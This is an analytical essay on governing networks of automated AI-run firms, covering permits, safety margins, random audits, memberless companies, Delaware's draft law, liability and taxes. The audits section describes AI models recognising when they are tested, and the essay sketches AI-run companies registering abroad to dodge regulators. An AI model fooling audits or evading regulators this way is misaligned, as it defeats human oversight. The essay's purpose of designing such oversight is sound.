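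Banks can also check who controls a firm before they open an account. *The Rights Monster*, by Hoel and Aguirre (2026), recommends that every AI system have a human controller. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Hoel and Aguirre suggest that new international standards against money laundering could cut off bank access for companies without a human controller. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) sets out a similar rule. A firm stays dormant unless its chain of control, whether made up of shell companies or machines, ends in a natural person or someone else who is legally accountable. If an AI system can set its own goals, somebody must also be able to control it, or recover control of it, while it runs. Because a firm can do nothing until it passes the check, a distracted regulator does less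 harm than under a rule that lets firms operate until somebody objects.

### Keeping one essential input in human hands

A network has closure only if it can get every essential input without people, so people can prevent closure by keeping control of one such input. Suppose no chip factory could run without a permit that a human agency renewed every month. The firms would then have a reason to keep the agency satisfied, which would restore some implicit alignment even if the agency understood little about the rest of the network.

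The price of the cheapest substitute limits how much people could ask for. If firms could replace a human skill for $50 million, they would never pay more than that for it, however essential it was. Research makes substitutes cheaper over time. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems stopped helping people once they could do enough of their own repairs. A legally required signature has no substitute, but a factory can physically run without one. A permit requirement therefore makes firms depend on people only if somebody is willing to close factories that lack the permit.

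Firms can also reduce their dependence on a physical input by stockpiling it. A firm that uses 100 units a month and buys 110 will have six months' supply in reserve after five years. A monthly permit is better in this respect because firms cannot stockpile permits for future months.

Bribery is harder to prevent. If nine officials decide by majority, the network has to win over five of them. Paying each one $100 million would be a trivial expense for a network worth trillions, and it might even be legal if the money came as a salary after the official left the agency. If the permit instead required the consent of most of a country's 100 million adults, offering each of them $1,000 a year would cost $100 billion a year. That money would go to the public, which is roughly what the safeguard was meant to secure. People could still sell their consent for too little, which is a good reason to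 make them renew it and never let them sell it permanently.

People must also be able to use their power over the network and survive. If the network grows their food, they can't credibly threaten to shut it down. Controlling permits to build new factories might therefore work better than controlling permits to run existing ones, because withholding building permits would stop the network's growth without emptying the shops. The agency could occasionally withhold a few to find out whether the firms still needed them.

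### Safety margins

A limit or a permit helps only if people use it in time. Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, addresses this problem. It starts with limits that a system must not cross and asks from which starting points some policy could keep the system within them forever. Those starting points make up the viability kernel. In the notation of *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), a system changes at the rate

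dx/dt = f(x, u)

where x is its state and u is the policy. A state is in the kernel if some choice of u over time keeps x within the limits from then on.

A system can be within its limits but already outside the kernel. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) gives the example of a lake surrounded by farms. The farms must produce enough for the farmers to make a living, without letting so much phosphorus build up that the lake fills with algae. From some states that meet both requirements, even the strictest policy will eventually violate one of them.

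The same reasoning applies to people's share of income. Suppose a country decides that people must always receive more than 30% of all income, with the rest staying in automated firms. The share can fall by at most 1.5 percentage points a quarter, and a new policy takes six quarters to stop the fall. The share could drop by 6 × 1.5 = 9 points in those six quarters, so the government must start the policy no later than when the share reaches 39%. If the share can fall twice as fast, it could drop by 18 points, and the government must start at 48%. A country at 35% with no policy under way would still be above its limit, but it could not be sure of staying above it.

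| Time before the policy works | Start at, if the share can fall 1.5 points a quarter | Start at, if it can fall 3 points a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Six quarters | 39% | 48% |
| Seven quarters, because statistics arrive a quarter late | 40.5% | 51% |
| Three years | 48% | 66% |

Three years may be more realistic than six quarters, since Edelman and colleagues observe that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades.

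This method requires an upper limit on how fast things can get worse, but not an exact model. Labor's share of US business output has fallen by about 0.05 points a quarter since 1960, so a limit of 1.5 points a quarter would be about thirty times the historical average. Even that limit might be too low. Suppose people's income stayed constant while automated firms kept everything they earned and doubled in size every 1.2 years, as in the input-output estimates for a fully automated economy. People's share would then fall from about 50.5% to 30% in six quarters.

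The policy must also stop the fall completely. If the share kept falling by even 0.25 points a quarter afterwards, no starting point would be safe forever. A country that acted at 45% would reach 36% when the policy took effect and 30% six years later.

The government doesn't have to find the whole kernel. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) explains that if some policy can always keep a system inside a set of states, that set is part of the kernel. Regulators can therefore choose a smaller region that is easier to prove safe. But they'll then sometimes act when they don't need to, and voters may lose patience with expensive measures against a fall that would have stopped at 45%.

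### Random audits

Suppose an agency randomly picks 3,000 of the decisions that automated firms made in a year, checks them thoroughly and finds no violations. If 0.1% of all decisions were violations, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate was below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of clean audits. The auditors need no theory of how the firms work, and the limit is the same whether the firms made a million decisions or a trillion.

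This bound covers how often firms break the rules, not how much harm they do. A 0.1% violation rate over a billion decisions means a million violations, and one of those might be a catastrophe. To show that failures were rarer than one in a million, the agency would need three million clean audits. If an audit takes one person a day, 3,000 audits would take about 14 person-years and three million would take about 14,000. Catalini and colleagues expect human checking to become the scarcest input in an automated economy, partly because experts are recording their knowledge in data that trains their replacements. Audits therefore suit frequent, modest harms such as overcharging.

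The 0.1% figure also depends on how the agency samples and on what the firms do in the meantime.

| What happens | Limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| All 3,000 audits are clean | 0.1% |
| Auditors find one violation | 0.16% |
| The audits are clean, but auditors miss half of all violations | 0.2% |
| The audits are clean, but firms replace their software every month, so each version gets only 250 audits | 1.2% for each version |
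| Auditors check 100 decisions at each of 30 firms, and each firm either always complies or never does | 9.5% of firms |

So the bound assumes stable behavior. After a software update, the agency has to start counting again.

It also assumes that firms can't foresee the audits. Some AI models recognize when they are being tested. If a firm's models can do this, a clean record would show only how they behave under observation. The agency can reduce this problem by choosing which decisions to audit after the firm has made them. This works only if the firm keeps complete and honest records that people can read. Markovic notes that the reasoning logs of one AI-run company could contain billions of documents, and that some developers are training models to reason in formats that are harder for people to follow. Hoel and Aguirre would ban reasoning that people can't read.

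### Companies without human members

Once an audit finds a violation, someone has to be held responsible for it. A court can fine a company or imprison the people who run it, but American law may already allow a company with no people in it, which would leave no one to imprison.

The usual legal form is a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in 2014 that a founder could write an operating agreement under which an LLC must follow a program's output, and then leave the company. The LLC would have no members, but it could own property, sign contracts and sue. The software wouldn't have to be intelligent. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern stresses that the company would still have to obey regulations and that a state could still dissolve it.

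Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, replied that no court would let an LLC continue after its only member had left. In a post on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) answers that courts would struggle to distinguish a company with no members from one with thousands who can act only unanimously, and so never act. Company law has also come to accept one-person companies, which lawyers once regarded as a loophole. And a single permissive state might be enough, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that registered it. Bayern's reading remains disputed, but his point about powerless members seems right. If so, a rule requiring human members would achieve little unless those members could act.

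LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that such companies are possible and considers them a threat to humanity. Their greatest advantage would be in crime, since nobody can imprison them and they don't fear being caught. LoPucki sees four weaknesses in the law. Software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries. Companies can move to another legal system quickly. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. And states compete for registrations, so a state that tightened its rules would mostly drive companies elsewhere.

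*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that there is less reason to worry, because governments can dissolve the corporations they create. This is a good answer for one company but a weaker one for a group. Hoel and Aguirre show this with a scenario described by Markovic, in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, its sister companies take over its assets and the group registers more companies.

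Legislators are now moving in opposite directions:

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Those who develop, modify or use AI can't defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own | In force since January 2026 |
| Idaho, North Dakota, Tennessee and Utah | AI can't be a legal person | Enacted |
| Missouri and Ohio | AI also couldn't serve as a company's officer, director or manager | Bills introduced |
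| Delaware | An AI agent could manage a company that has exactly one member | Draft bill |
| Argentina | A new type of corporation would need no humans | President Javier Milei proposed it in June 2026 |

The four state bans listed in AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* may do little about automated firms because, as Markovic points out, the legal person would be an ordinary company run by software. The bills from the Ohio Legislature and the Missouri Senate are more relevant because they cover the jobs that software would do. Even these would allow a human director to approve whatever an AI system recommended.

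Delaware matters most because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that an AI system probably couldn't start an LLC under current rules because they require "human touches." This is consistent with Bayern's scenario, in which the founder is human.

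The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would allow AI-managed companies in a supervised trial. It would rule out Bayern's company, because a company with no member would have to dissolve. One AI company also couldn't own another. The member would have to keep the company's capital above a minimum set by the secretary of state. A member who did so could avoid liability for what the AI did, except in cases such as fraud or business outside the company's stated purpose. The law would presume that the AI intended any consequence a reasonable person could have foreseen.

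But in the trial the member would always be another Delaware company or similar entity, and the bill doesn't require the chain of ownership to end in a person. It does require an individual as a point of contact, but the contact has no power over the firm. Markovic reports that the draft has cleared a legislative subcommittee, though according to Quinn, nobody had introduced it in the legislature as of mid-November.

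### Owners, liability, expiry and separate powers

Hoel and Aguirre think the law should make a particular person answerable for each company, and that this person should have the power to control it. Regulators would then have someone to question, who would also have a reason to be careful. The proposal assumes this person is really in charge. Hoel and Aguirre admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to act as the responsible human, or how far one country could restrict companies formed in another. Ownership also becomes a weak form of control once firms no longer need their owners for anything.

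Liability means that a firm pays for the harm it causes. Suppose breaking a rule would earn a firm $10 million and the chance of getting caught is 20%. The fine would have to exceed $50 million to make this unprofitable. But if the firm owns only $5 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected penalty is $1 million and breaking the rule is still profitable. The threat of prison, which might make a human manager hesitate, doesn't apply to an AI manager.

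The Delaware draft includes the obvious remedy, a minimum capital requirement, but Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, argues that it won't be enough (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). AI companies cost almost nothing to create, so owners can divide a business among many companies with little money in each. Many of these companies may also run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm in all of them at once.

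Shared defects are a particular problem for insurance. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage in a year. If their failures are unrelated, about ten firms will fail each year, and an insurer with $200 million can nearly always pay. If all the firms fail together, the insurer owes nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year in a hundred. Zucca concludes that the model's developer has the decisive influence over such harm but bears only a small fraction of it under current law. Making developers pay more seems sensible, although even a large developer might be unable to pay $10 billion.

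A company with an expiring charter closes unless somebody renews it, while an ordinary company continues by default. Renewal dates help prevent institutional drift by giving people a regular occasion to ask whether the firm still serves its purpose. Under Delaware's draft law, each test would have to finish within 24 months, and the law itself would lapse 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. Applicants would also have to submit a wind-down plan and swear that they could terminate the AI agent.

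Charter expiry fails as a safeguard when renewal becomes a formality, and it can also fail because the firm has become essential. A region that gets all its medicine from one automated firm can't let that firm's charter lapse, so it would need a second supplier before the renewal date.

Governments could also divide power among AI agents, as constitutions divide it among branches of government. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a design in which some agents set the rules for a task, others carry it out, and others check the result before it takes effect. Ruan works for a foundation that has its own digital token for this system. The paper illustrates the design with a worked example but does not test it in a real business.

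If the agents doing the work break a rule in 1% of tasks and the agents checking it catch nine violations out of ten, violations get through in only 0.1% of tasks. But if both run on the same model and have the same blind spots, the figure could stay close to 1%. The agents therefore need different developers as well as different roles, and the firm should not choose its own checkers.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, whom Markovic cites as critics of Hoel and Aguirre's position, have argued that giving AI systems some legal rights could make people safer. An AI system that can own property and rely on contracts has something to gain from peaceful trade with people. That incentive would weaken in a self-perpetuating economy, where AI systems could get everything they needed from each other.

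### Taxing activity that never reaches people

A tax can secure a share of output for people without anyone deciding what firms should make. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write. With a 10% tax, a company whose tokens cost $1 would pay 10 cents in tax. The cloud company that runs the model would verify the token count. It would first test the model from outside, then use a typical rate for similar models, and inspect the model itself if neither worked. Models that firms run on their own computers remain an unsolved problem.

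Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, exempting sales between businesses so that the tax doesn't discourage investment, which is standard advice for a consumption tax. But the exemption would also cover a network of firms that traded only with one another. Irwin and colleagues designed the tax for a period in which people are still the main consumers, which they distinguish from a later one in which AI both produces and consumes.

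A tax for the later period would have to fall on what firms keep. Suppose every firm owes 2% of its resources each year, minus whatever it has paid to people. A firm that pays people 1% then owes another 1%, and a firm that pays nobody owes the full 2%, so both have 98% left to invest. Paying people up to 2% would no longer put a firm at a disadvantage, so competition would stop selecting against firms that do it.

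This assumes the tax authority can tell a real payout from a transfer to an account the firm controls. It also assumes firms can't escape by moving, which is doubtful if countries compete for them as American states compete for company registrations. Charging the tax where firms use land and electricity would help, since mines and power stations are harder to move than a registered office.

### Whether the enforcer depends on the firms

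Every safeguard so far needs an enforcer, and that enforcer may come to depend on the firms. Delaware shows how this might begin. A July commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a legal identity would make an AI system's conduct visible and give injured people somebody to sue. Patibanda-Sanchez wrote it with John Nay, the chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Norm Ai also leads the partnership working out how industry would take part. When the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote online that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent, Delaware's governor replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware.

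None of this is improper, and a state that wants to regulate AI needs advice from people who understand it. But each AI company would pay Delaware $1,000 a year, so 100,000 of them would bring in $100 million. A state that relied on that income would hesitate to close them. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this hesitation because the draft exempts many records from public disclosure. Nobody could appeal the oversight committee's final decisions under the state's administrative procedure law, either.

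Taxes could create the same problem on a larger scale. Irwin and colleagues warn that a government funded by taxes from AI would have less reason to look after its citizens, much like one funded by oil. They want legislators to pass such taxes early, while governments still need people's support. Sending the money directly to citizens would help too, since officials would have less to lose from closing a firm.

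An enforcement agency needs more than money. The test for closure applies here too, and involves listing everything the agency can't do without and asking who supplies it. If automated firms provide its electricity, its computers and the AI that reads its audit reports, they could disable it without breaking any law. An agency that could work for a year without those firms would be in a much stronger position, even if it was slower and more expensive.

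### Which safeguards fail together

Two safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.25% of years. But if 2 of those 5 percentage points come from one shared cause, such as a government that gives in to the firms, both fail in about 2.1% of years, more than eight times as often.

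| Safeguard | What it secures | What it assumes | How it fails | What it tends to fail with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on power, chips or payments | A ceiling on what firms use | No other source, and a supplier that will refuse | Firms find another source or get the limit raised | A human-held input, if both rely on the same supply |
| A human-held input | A reason for firms to serve people | No cheap substitute, and holders who can refuse | Firms replace the input or buy its holders | Limits, for the same reason |
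| Safety margin | Enough time to act | A known top speed and a policy that stops the fall | The fall speeds up or the policy comes late | Whatever policy it relies on |
| Random audits | A low rate of ordinary violations | Stable behavior and unforeseen audits | Software changes or recognizes the audits | Liability |
| Legal institutions | Somebody who answers for harm, and income for people | Courts and tax offices that firms can't avoid | Firms move, hold too little money or win over the government | Audits, and each other |

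Relying only on audits and liability is risky, because a court can't punish a violation that nobody detects. Ownership requirements and taxes also tend to fail together, since a firm may avoid both by moving abroad. A government uses a safety margin to decide when to apply another safeguard, so the margin is worthless if that safeguard doesn't work.

A cap on electricity and random audits are a better pair. New software could fool the auditors without producing any more electricity, and a firm that built its own power station would still have to pass its audits. The cap and the audits stay independent only if different agencies run them and neither agency relies on the network's AI.

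Both would still fail if the firms won over the whole government. Permits that need the consent of most adults would protect against that, because no small group could grant them. But somebody would still have to close a factory that ran without a permit, so the people who control its electricity would need to be accountable to those voters and able to cut the supply by hand.
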